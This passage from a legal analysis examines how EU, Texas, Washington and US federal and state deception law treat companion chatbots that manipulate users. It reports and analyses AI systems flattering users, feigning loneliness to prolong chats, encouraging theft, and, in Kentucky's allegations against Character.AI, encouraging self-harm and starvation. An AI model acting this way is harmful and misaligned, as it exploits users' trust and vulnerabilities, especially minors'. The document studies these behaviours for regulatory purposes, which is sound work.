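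The provider's knowledge can matter under this provision. The Commission writes in paragraph 110 that a system which disadvantages poorer people because of biased training data does not automatically exploit them. But it does so if the provider knows about the unlawful discrimination and the significant harm likely to follow, and does nothing to correct it. By analogy, an internal test like the one at stage three would be very damaging to the provider of a chatbot that had learned to plead more with teenagers.

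### Fines and enforcement

An authority can fine a company that breaches Article 5 up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. The lower limit applies to smaller businesses, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) notes, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks a fine of at most €700,000. National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall the system.

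Intent matters again when an authority sets the fine. Under Article 99(7), it must consider, among other factors, whether the infringement was intentional or negligent and what the company did to reduce the harm. The managers at stage three could therefore expect a larger fine than a maker that overlooked the same behaviour.

Any fine may even require at least negligence. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains a similar list of factors, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court of Justice held that authorities may impose GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. If the Court read the AI Act the same way, an authority could order a blameless provider to fix or withdraw its chatbot but could not fine it.

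By early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a decision under Article 5(1)(a). The prohibition has applied since February 2025, but the rules on enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office gained powers over prohibited practices on the same date, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Italy has fined the companion app Replika €5 million, but Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that the fine was for breaches of the GDPR.

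In its first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, the European Commission considered whether to change the list of prohibitions. Most member states saw no need for changes, partly because they had little experience with the existing prohibitions. Respondents to a public consultation repeatedly raised companion apps, and several asked about addictive design. The Commission replied that the most harmful cases may already fall under Article 5 and promised to monitor both issues.

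The review did find a gap for AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission concluded that Article 5(1)(a) does not cover these systems because they do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. This confirms that the harm must follow from a decision the system has distorted. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, has since banned systems that generate such images or child sexual abuse material. The ban starts on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

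These changes do not concern manipulative chatbots. The guidelines also appear to be unchanged, since the European Commission's page for them, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), listed no revised version in June 2026.

### Objections to the threshold and the undefined terms

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the threshold for a breach is high and partly subjective. An authority has to show that every condition is met, and the Act leaves "purposefully manipulative", "deceptive techniques", "significant harm" and "vulnerabilities" undefined. Two authorities could examine the same chatbot logs and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the law. Companies that want to comply can't tell in advance how much attachment is too much. Several scholars have proposed replacement definitions.

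One reply is that Article 5 is a ban backed by heavy fines and was not meant to cover every manipulative product. Without a harm threshold, it might catch the music service in paragraph 134 that infers users' moods to choose songs, or the chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Flexible terms can also cover emergent behaviour, whereas a closed list of techniques drawn up in 2021 would probably not have included a chatbot that says it will be lonely.

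The Commission can also reduce the vagueness over time, and it has borrowed some concepts, such as the average consumer, from consumer law that courts have interpreted for years. But consumer law does little to clarify "significant harm", because it contains no such threshold. The critics have the stronger argument on this point. For a companion app, the outcome depends on when attachment becomes significant harm, and the guidelines give an authority factors to weigh but no way to measure the result.

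### Consumer law without the harm threshold

The threshold would matter less if another law dealt with the manipulation that falls below it. The main candidate is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which prohibits misleading and aggressive practices by businesses towards consumers. A practice is unlawful under the directive if it is likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. As the European Commission explains in paragraph 80, nobody has to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour. Nobody has to prove significant harm either.

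This makes the directive a better fit for the example app at bedtime, although it also has limits. A plea that stops a user from cancelling a paid subscription clearly affects a transaction. Ten more minutes in a free chat is less obviously a transaction, but the Commission counted the decision to keep using a service as transactional in its 2021 guidance on the directive. An authority would also have to show that a plea is misleading or aggressive enough to sway an average consumer. The evidence that pleas delay people by less than a minute on average would help the maker. The maker's knowledge would matter little, since the test concerns the practice and its likely influence.

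On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive. The proposal keeps the directive's structure and its definitions of misleading and aggressive practices, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). It adds restrictions on addictive design and an explicit ban on "dark patterns", which are online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or distort their economic behaviour. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) notes that a breach of the new rules would be an unfair practice without separate proof that it was misleading or aggressive.

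It isn't yet clear how well these rules would fit a chatbot. The definition of dark patterns covers how an interface is designed, organised or operated. A cancellation button hidden in a menu qualifies, but it is harder to say whether a sentence that a language model writes for one user does. The rules on addictive design may be more relevant. A Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *Evropský návrh chce omezit praktiky nutící uživatele trávit na internetu více času*, says they would also apply to AI chatbots that encourage users to keep coming back.

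The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. Until then, the directive continues to apply.

A separate proposal of 17 September 2026, the KIDS Act, addresses companion apps more directly. According to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, it would require providers of companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also apply to general conversational chatbots. This effect-based rule concerns dependency itself, so an authority would not have to prove that the dependency led to further significant harm. But Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may take a long time to emerge, an evidence problem that also arises under the AI Act.

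The Digital Fairness Act would protect adults by letting them turn addictive features off, which critics consider too weak. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, who called the opt-out a "historic mistake". Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member, objected that it makes users responsible even though the apps are designed to undermine their choice. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes a similar complaint on behalf of a digital rights group but welcomes much of the proposal.

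Emergent behaviour complicates this dispute because it is harder to switch off. A company can easily let users turn off autoplay or endless scrolling, because its engineers built those features. The example app's pleading is not a separate feature, so its maker would have to find the behaviour in the transcripts and train or filter it out before it could offer users a way to turn it off.

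## Two American state laws: intent in Texas, cause in Washington

Texas lawmakers started from the European rule on manipulation and ended with one that depends on intent. The first draft of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act could have covered unplanned manipulation. The Act in force since 1 January 2026 bans only conduct that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. A Washington State law from March 2026 instead lists manipulative techniques that companion chatbots use on minors, such as feigning loneliness when a user wants to leave. Most of these techniques are covered regardless of intent, but companies only have to take reasonable measures against them.

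### How "effect" left the Texas bill

Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, filed the first bill, *H.B. No. 1709*, in the Texas Legislature in December 2024. Section 551.051 followed the EU AI Act's ban almost word for word, keeping both the phrase "with the objective or the effect" and the requirement of significant harm. Section 551.055 used the same phrase about systems that exploit characteristics such as race, disability or economic situation, but any harm was enough. A Texas court applying the bill would have faced the same questions as a European one, including what "purposefully manipulative" means when nobody intended to manipulate.

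In March 2025, Capriglione replaced the bill with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, which as filed contained two rules on manipulation. One prohibited intentionally developing or deploying an AI system to incite self-harm, harm to others or crime. The other stated that an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices", a term that Texas consumer law defines. Taken literally, the second rule concerned the software's intent, although the drafters probably meant the company's. Under the literal reading, a court would have needed evidence of the system's own goals, perhaps from a test like the one by Højmark and colleagues.

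A House committee removed the rule on deceptive practices, a change that the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* lists without comment. Section 552.052 of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, as enacted, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" one of the three acts.

| | HB 1709 (December 2024) | HB 149 as filed (March 2025) | HB 149 as enacted (June 2025) |
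|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation covered | Distorting behaviour by impairing informed decisions | Inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime; deceptive trade practices | Inciting self-harm, harm to others or crime |
| Intent or effect | "the objective or the effect" | "intentionally" | "intentionally aims" |
| Harm required | Significant harm, actual or likely | None | None |
| Time to cure a violation | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |
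| Defence for a company that finds the violation itself | None | Yes, if it also cures the violation | Yes, with no stated duty to cure |

The enacted rule is stricter than the European one in one respect. A company that built a chatbot to urge people to kill themselves would break Texas law even if the chatbot was unlikely to persuade anyone. But the rule does not cover ordinary manipulation, such as misleading someone into a bad purchase.

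### Who pressed for a narrower law

The technology industry called HB 1709 too broad and burdensome, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025), and the bill never reached a House committee. Before Capriglione filed it, a group of organisations had already warned that an early draft would raise compliance costs and stifle the state's AI industry, in a letter published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Texas Lawmakers Against Heavy-Handed Regulation Of AI*.

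The Transparency Coalition, which follows AI legislation, attributes the retreat to national politics. Its guide, *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025), describes a technology lobby emboldened by President Trump's return to office and says that Capriglione's fellow Republicans became less supportive of the bill in February 2025. Czerniawski (2025), testifying for the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, told the Texas committee that Virginia's governor had just vetoed a similar bill.

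In *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, an article by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Capriglione said he wanted to protect people from the biggest harms without being "overburdensome", and that "listening to industry" was part of this. In the same article, Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, suggested that legislators may also have hoped to placate members of Congress who were considering a ban on state AI laws.

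Most of these objections concerned the cost and breadth of the bill, much of which dealt with AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. A lawyer writing in Fulton Jeang's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) did compare the manipulation clauses. They found the European wording "swampy" and the new wording more precise, but objected mainly to the phrase "subliminal techniques", not to the word "effect". None of these critics argued that a company should escape liability for manipulation it did not intend. The exemption for unintended manipulation may therefore have been a by-product of shrinking the bill.

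NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, objected even to the narrower bill, arguing that its unclear definition of intent would make developers liable for illegal outputs that users had prompted. The final Act partly addresses this objection by barring courts from holding a company liable when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way.

### What "intentionally aims" requires

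The Act does not define "intentionally", so it matters that tort law and the *Model Penal Code* disagree over whether intent includes knowledge. According to IAPP, Capriglione said that much of the Act was meant to stop businesses from "knowingly" deploying harmful systems. On that view, a company that knew what its chatbot would do might be liable. But a person can know that something will happen without aiming at it, and a court that gives "aims" its ordinary meaning will look for a purpose.

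The attorney general must prove intent under section 552.052, the section on manipulation, but two differences from neighbouring sections make this easier. The Act's bans on child sexual abuse material and on infringing constitutional rights require a "sole intent". Section 552.052 does not, so a company that deliberately encouraged crime could not defend itself by showing that it also wanted to make money. Under the section on discrimination, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent. Section 552.052 has no such provision, so the attorney general could argue that a consistent pattern of harmful replies is evidence of intent.

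The company must aim to encourage the act but, like the prankster in *Villa v. Derouen*, it need not want anyone hurt. Even so, the example app falls outside the Texas ban at all three stages. Asking for a few more minutes at bedtime does not encourage self-harm in any ordinary sense, and quitting a job is legal.

Other emergent behaviour could fit the ban better. The model that Williams and colleagues trained encouraged a simulated user to steal medication, which is criminal activity. A variant of the example app might similarly learn to encourage theft because some users rate such replies highly. At stage one, nobody has noticed the behaviour, so nobody intends it. At stage two, published research has made it foreseeable. The maker might then be negligent, but section 552.052 does not cover negligence.

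At stage three, an internal test shows that the app encourages some users to steal, and the managers release the next version unchanged. The ban covers deploying a system as well as developing one, so the attorney general could treat this release as a new act and examine what the managers intended at the time. They knew the app would encourage theft, but if a court requires purpose, the outcome depends on why they kept the behaviour. If they kept it because those replies raise ratings, they chose encouragement as a means, and people normally intend the means they choose. If they wanted a generally agreeable app and only tolerated the encouragement of theft, they lacked that purpose.

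To help distinguish the two cases, the company, or an expert working for the attorney general, could remove only the replies that encourage theft and see whether ratings fall. If ratings barely change, the managers gained little from those replies, so it is less likely that they kept them as a means to higher ratings.

### The defence for a company that tests

Section 552.105 protects a defendant who "discovers a violation" through testing, feedback from another person or following state guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The March 2025 version also required the company to cure what it found, but the enacted version does not. Read literally, the enacted version protects the maker at stage three because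 it discovered the violation through testing, even though the same test proves its knowledge.

The attorney general can answer that nobody aimed at anything prohibited until the managers read the test results, so the tests had no violation to discover. Any violation began when the managers decided to keep the behaviour, and no test uncovered that decision. The defence would still help a company whose testers found that a rogue employee had deliberately trained a chatbot to incite violence. The company's lawyers could reply that legislators considered the word "cures" and dropped it. But the attorney general's reading fits the rest of the Act better, because the Act defines the violation by its aim.

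The Act also creates a rebuttable presumption that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", so the attorney general would have to prove carelessness in any case where care was at issue. But the chapter imposes no duty of reasonable care anywhere else. HB 1709 imposed such duties and gave the presumption only to companies that had complied with them. The presumption should make little difference in a manipulation case under the enacted law, because proving carelessness would not prove intent.

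A company can also avoid a penalty after the attorney general accuses it. The attorney general must send a written notice and wait 60 days before suing. If the company cures the violation in that time, documents how and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that this right to cure has no expiry date. A company could keep a profitable behaviour until a notice arrives, then remove it without paying a penalty.

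A court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation that a company does not cure and $80,000 to $200,000 for each that it cannot cure, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. Capriglione told IAPP that an insurer whose AI tool wrongly rejected 5,000 homeowners could be liable for every rejection. If a court counted a chatbot's messages in the same way, 1,000 curable violations left uncured would cost the company at least $10 million.

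Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, and the Act gives individuals no right to sue. The Texas Tribune quotes Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, as saying that laws without private suits often amount to "nice words and sentiments". David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a research institute that supported the bill, preferred "compliance rather than punishment" and welcomed protection from a "litigious hellscape". In *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee*, TCJL, a group that campaigns to limit civil lawsuits, also praised the committee for barring private suits.

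The attorney general's power to investigate is much wider than the ban. After a single complaint, he can demand descriptions of a system's purpose and training data, the metrics a company uses to evaluate it and its known limitations. These demands could reveal some of the records that show where a companion app's pleading came from. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) predicted that the Act would lead to many investigations and few penalties, and advised companies to document their systems' intended purposes as protection against accusations of intent. Such a document would help a company accused of emergent manipulation, because it would state an innocent purpose, but it would not explain why managers kept a behaviour after discovering it.

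### Washington's list of techniques

Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, requested a law on companion chatbots and made it one of his priorities for 2026, as OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026) reports. Legislators in at least 27 states introduced chatbot bills that year. Washington's bill passed the Senate 43 to 5 and the House 74 to 21. Ferguson signed it on 24 March, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

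The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers any AI system that gives human-like responses in ordinary language and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It exempts some customer service bots, video game characters, voice assistants and teaching tools. The definition depends on what a system can do, not on how its maker advertises it, so a general chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may qualify. Its duties apply to the operator, defined as whoever makes the chatbot available or controls access to it, even if another company trained the underlying model.

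Washington's rules on manipulation apply if the operator knows that a user is under 18 or the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques, which cause" the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". This wording requires a causal link between the technique and the relationship, but not intent, significant harm or a distorted decision, so it avoids the hardest parts of a case under the EU AI Act.

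The law lists eight examples. Three of them contain the words "designed to", which bring purpose back in.

| Technique | Words about purpose | The example app with a teenage user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | None | No sign of it |
| Excessive praise | "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Overpraises, but the purpose is debatable |
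| Mimicking a romantic partner or building romantic bonds | None | Does so when it plays a partner |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account | None | Says that it will be lonely |
| Promoting isolation, exclusive reliance on the chatbot or similar dependence | "designed to promote" | No sign of it |
| Encouraging minors to keep information from parents or other trusted adults | None | No sign of it |
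| Discouraging breaks or suggesting a need to return often | "designed to discourage … or to suggest" | Asks for a few more minutes, but the purpose is debatable |
| Asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship | None | No sign of it |

"Designed to" could refer to the company's aim, in which case the example app's praise would not count at stage one, because nobody at the company wanted to use praise to create attachment. The phrase could also refer to the purpose of the words themselves, much as the European Commission reads "purposefully manipulative". A remark such as "You're brilliant, don't go yet" would then count whoever or whatever produced it. A plain compliment on a business plan would be harder to classify, because its wording doesn't show whether it serves to prolong use.

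One reason to treat praise and loneliness differently is that praise is often sincere or useful, so a rule against it needs a way to separate encouragement from manipulation. Outside a story, a chatbot's claim to feel abandoned when a child says goodnight has no comparable innocent use. The drafters may also have left "designed to" out of the loneliness example because the timing makes the purpose plain.

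Some of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found fit the list better than others. Claims of hurt clearly match the loneliness example. The "one more thing" reply, which kept people in the chat longest, is harder to bring within the law because it simulates no distress. It would count only as a statement designed to discourage breaks, or under the general words about prolonging an emotional relationship, which can cover tactics beyond the eight examples. A company could argue that curiosity prolongs a conversation but not a relationship.

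### From a flat ban to reasonable measures

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026), as first filed, required operators to "prohibit the use of" manipulative engagement techniques with known minors. It gave three examples: prompting users to return, praising them excessively and simulating distress when they say goodbye. Before passing the bill, legislators expanded the list to eight examples and extended the duties to chatbots directed to minors. They also weakened the duty, so operators now have to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit" the techniques.

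Under the original wording, which was close to strict liability, a single plea to a child whose age the operator knew could have been a breach, however carefully the operator had tested its chatbot. Under the enacted wording, a court must ask what a reasonable operator would have done, which is much closer to negligence. An operator may therefore comply if it tests thoroughly and removes the pleas it finds, even if it misses one. The law does not require awareness, so an operator that takes no measures breaches its duty even if it never learns that its chatbot pleads.

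The change suits a technology whose output nobody can fully control. Filtering did not stop all of the manipulation in the Williams experiment, and an absolute ban would punish an operator that had done everything currently possible. But a company can argue that whatever measures its competitors take must be reasonable, and the law doesn't specify a test.

The word "prohibit" creates a smaller ambiguity. Operators must take measures to "prevent" sexual content and must "prohibit and prevent" claims to be human, but the law requires them only to "prohibit" manipulative techniques. A company might therefore argue that a written policy or an instruction to the chatbot is enough. However, a court should expect some check that the instruction works, because a rule addressed to software does nothing unless it changes the software's behaviour.

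### Are the terms too vague?

Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), a comment the libertarian think tank sent to legislators in February, argues that companies cannot reliably comply with terms such as "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". Courts would have to decide cases on tone, context and intent, and cautious companies would restrict harmless conversations. The foundation also warns that, because the bill does not explain how companies should establish a user's age, they might collect more personal data than they need or restrict lawful services for everyone.

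The foundation instead proposed rules on concrete features and a defence for companies that disclose that the chatbot is an AI, stop it from claiming to be human and maintain a protocol for users in crisis. In the foundation's draft, this defence did not cover breaches of the manipulation rules, so it would not have helped a company accused of excessive praise. Legislators did not adopt the defence.

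Research on chatbots leaves the objection fairly weak for pleas at goodbye but still strong for praise. A company could test for simulated loneliness, the fourth example on Washington's list, by sorting its chatbot's farewell replies as De Freitas and colleagues did. Graders can also score the intensity of praise, but the scores don't establish where praise becomes excessive or what it was designed to do.

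Other critics thought the list too short. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus argued that a chatbot's most powerful manipulative technique is to call itself "I", which the bill did not mention. Use of the first person is easy to test for, unlike excessive praise, but banning it would affect nearly every chatbot conversation. The Nexus of Privacy's *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*, from the newsletter Pincus runs, asked legislators to protect adults from manipulation as well, but they did not. For adults, the law requires a protocol for users at risk of self-harm and a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human. Judging by the Cheng study, the reminder will probably do little against flattery.

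### The example app in Washington

The example app's maker sells to the general public, so its duties depend partly on what it knows about its users' ages. Suppose users enter a date of birth when they register and some are 15. For those users, the app's claim to be lonely at bedtime matches the list exactly. The maker could still argue that the pleas do not "cause" an emotional relationship to continue, since claims of hurt delayed people only briefly in the De Freitas experiment. But the maker found at stage three that pleas raise next-day return, which would undermine that argument if the effect also held for teenagers.

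At stage one, nobody at the company has taken any measures against pleading. Ignorance is a poor excuse, because every operator can learn from the statute what to look for. Checking a sample of farewell replies takes little effort, so a court could easily find that a reasonable operator would have done it. The published research at stage two changes little, since operators already had that warning from the statute. At stage three, the managers have found the pleas and kept them because they bring users back, which would be very hard to describe as taking reasonable measures.

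Whether the law covers the overpraise depends more on what the maker knew. At stage one, a court would have to decide whether praise that training favoured counts as "designed to" prolong use. The internal test at stage three does not settle this, because it measured pleas, not praise. If the maker ran a similar test on praise and kept the praise because it brought teenagers back, even a narrow reading of "designed to" would cover it, since the maker would have chosen it to prolong use.

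The romantic character is a simpler case. The maker sells the app as a friend or partner and would have to stop it from playing a partner with known minors, even though that feature is not emergent. Neither these rules nor the Texas ban would help an adult who quits a job after the app calls an untested business plan brilliant.

Breaching Washington's law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both individuals and the attorney general can sue. LexBlog notes that the law provides no statutory damages, which are fixed sums a court can award without proof of the amount lost. The Consumer Protection Act compensates people for injury to business or property, so it is a poor remedy for a teenager whose only injury is distress or lost sleep.

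### Oregon and California

Oregon's law, SB 1546, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Like Washington's, it restricts manipulative engagement techniques, but LexBlog reports that it adds statutory damages, so a family could sue without first calculating the harm in dollars. California passed its companion law before either state. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) says that California's law relies more on disclosure and lacks the other two states' stronger bans on manipulation. Operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If they know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the user is talking to a chatbot and recommend a break every three hours. The example app could recommend a break and still plead with the teenager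 to stay when they tried to take it.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Nobody can enforce Washington's rules before January 2027. In Texas, the House committee's version gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026 to launch an online complaints page, eight months after the ban took effect. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon considers it unclear whether the attorney general can demand information from a company without a complaint. When Abbott signed the Act, Brown told IAPP that nobody knew how the attorney general would interpret it, and that much would be decided case by case.

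Congress could make these questions irrelevant through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2025 it considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In his signing message (Office of the Texas Governor, *Texas HB 149 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act*), Abbott said he signed the bill because it was unclear what federal law would ultimately require. Congress dropped the proposal soon afterwards, as Ferraro and Saber note.

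In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. He told the advisers to exempt state child-safety protections, which would favour Washington's rules for minors over a general ban like the one in Texas. The following month, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) urged Congress to adopt a temporary federal framework while it worked on a permanent one. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the Texas and Washington laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

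## US deception law and Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Older and broader laws than those of Texas and Washington might protect adults who use the example app. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and every state has a similar statute.

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a company can deceive people without meaning to, whereas common-law fraud requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false or does not care. A maker therefore cannot defend itself just by showing that its chatbot learned to flatter in training. But a deceptive practice must be likely to mislead people, and it is hard to say what false belief "I'll miss you" creates. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI as the first that a state has brought over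 harm from chatbots. The case relies heavily on what the company told the public about safety.

### Deception without intent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces section 5, set out its test in the 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*. The test has three elements:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. If a company targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.
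3. It is material. As the FTC (2016) restated the point, it would probably affect the consumer's conduct or decisions about a product.

None of these elements concerns the company's state of mind, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *FTC v. Verity International* (2006). The defendants had billed telephone subscribers for access to adult websites and led them to believe they had to pay, even when somebody else had used the line. The court held that the FTC did not have to show intent to deceive if the practice was likely to mislead reasonable consumers.

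An older Supreme Court case, *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), is closer to emergent behaviour. Lumber companies sold a yellow pine under the trade name "California white pine". Even if they had adopted the name innocently, the Court saw a kind of fraud in "clinging to a benefit which is the product of misrepresentation, however innocently made". The case arose under section 5's ban on unfair competition, before Congress added the words about deceptive practices, but the reasoning fits the example app at stage three, when the managers knowingly keep the pleas. The comparison works only if the pleas misrepresent something, as the name of the wood did.

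### Unfairness

Unfairness has a separate test, in 15 U.S.C. 45(n). A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A practice can meet this test even if the company said nothing false. The FTC can prove deception without showing actual injury, according to a legal outline from ACC, an association of company lawyers.

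The FTC's decision in *International Harvester* (1984) illustrates the difference. The company knew that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors and burn the driver, but it did not adequately warn owners. The FTC found that this silence was not deceptive, because accidents were so rare that buyers had no false impression of the tractors' general fitness. It still found the silence unfair, because the burns were severe and drivers could not guard against a danger they did not know about.

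Unfairness does not require bad intent either. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let customers create cheques without properly checking that they controlled the bank accounts, and fraudsters exploited this. An appeals court held the company liable because the injury was a predictable consequence of how it ran the service. Foreseeability therefore helps establish responsibility, as it does in the European Commission's guidelines.

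### Where knowledge matters

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. It can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks a specific FTC rule, but only if the company knew, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knew, that the rule prohibited its conduct. The FTC can also seek penalties when it has already condemned the same practice in a contested case against someone else, provided the company actually knew the practice was unlawful. It does not have to show either kind of knowledge to penalise a company for disobeying an order addressed to it.

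The FTC appears to have no rule on flattery or on how chatbots respond to goodbyes, so the example app's maker would probably face an order to stop, and a penalty only if it disobeyed.

Knowledge also matters when the FTC seeks money from individuals. In *FTC v. Amy Travel Service* (1989), an appeals court required proof that a manager had taken part in the deception or had authority to control it, and had known about the misrepresentation, been recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. If the example app's pleas are deceptive, the managers at stage three meet this standard because they read the test results. At stage one, they would probably not be personally liable, even if the company had to change the app.

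### How state laws differ

Washington's Consumer Protection Act, through which the state also enforces its companion chatbot law, follows the federal approach. In *Hangman Ridge* (1986), the state's Supreme Court held that a practice need only have the capacity to deceive a substantial portion of the public. Colorado's statute, by contrast, bans false claims about a product's characteristics or benefits only if the seller makes them "knowingly or recklessly". At stage one, the example app's maker would have a defence in Colorado that it would lack in Washington.

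The New Jersey Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sears* (1994) that a seller can be liable for a false statement regardless of intent, but for an omission only if the seller knowingly concealed something. A maker that advertised "honest advice" could thus be liable for its chatbot's flattery from the first day, while one that merely failed to mention the flattery would be liable only after learning of it.

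Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act bans "unfair, false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" without mentioning intent. It defines "unfair" as "unconscionable", which is probably a harder standard to meet than the federal test. In *Capitol Cadillac Olds v. Roberts* (1991), a case against a car dealer, the state's Supreme Court said that the Act does not cover incompetent performance of a contract unless some of the conduct was intentional or grossly negligent. Character.AI could argue that a badly trained chatbot is merely incompetence. Kentucky could answer that it is suing over false assurances to the public and a dangerous product, not a badly performed contract.

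### What Kentucky alleges

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that the company or other users have written. The *Complaint* (2026) that the Kentucky Attorney General's Office filed on 8 January names the company, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (who is not the researcher behind the farewell study). It alleges that the chatbots encouraged suicide, self-injury, isolation and drug use, manipulated users psychologically, and drew minors into sexual conversations.

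Many passages in the January version were blacked out because they came from documents the company had marked confidential. Russell Coleman, the attorney general, filed an unredacted version on 7 October. According to The Indian Express, it describes chats from 2025 in which one chatbot allegedly insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. The newspaper reports that it is unclear how these chats came about. They would be weaker evidence if a tester had steered the characters towards cruelty than if a teenager had met it by chance. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour in October, but the company had changed its safeguards since the chats took place.

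The complaint has five counts. The first alleges unfair, false, misleading and deceptive practices under the Consumer Protection Act, and the second challenges the collection of children's data under the same Act. The other three rely on the state's new data protection law, older privacy protections, and unjust enrichment, a common-law claim to recover profits that a defendant should not keep. Only the first count deals directly with manipulation, and it combines several kinds of conduct.

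| Kind of conduct | What Kentucky alleges | How the complaint ties it to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Human-like characters that foster emotional bonds, with weak filters and age checks | The company chose these features and knew the risks |
| Chatbot output | Claims to be real, encouragement of self-harm, sexual talk with minors | The company built and trained the system that wrote the words |
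| Public statements | Assurances that the product was safe for all users | The company and its executives made them |
| Silence | No warning that chatbots would manipulate users or encourage isolation | The company had data on the risks that outsiders lacked |

Kentucky's most conventional deception claim is based on the company's public statements. By early 2024, according to the complaint, Character.AI's website stated that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". Shazeer had said in 2023 that it would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". If reasonable parents took such remarks as assurances of safety, Kentucky can compare them with what the chatbots did, without having to show why the chatbots did it. The company could reply that "should never" describes an aim rather than a guarantee, and that Shazeer's remark was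 an obviously enthusiastic prediction.

The line between design and output is less clear. Kentucky argues in its complaint that the company exercises "full control" over the model's training and safety filters, so harmful replies are the company's own content. It makes this argument partly because Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from liability for what other people post. Characters written by users complicate the argument, because a user may have asked for some of the behaviour in the character's description.

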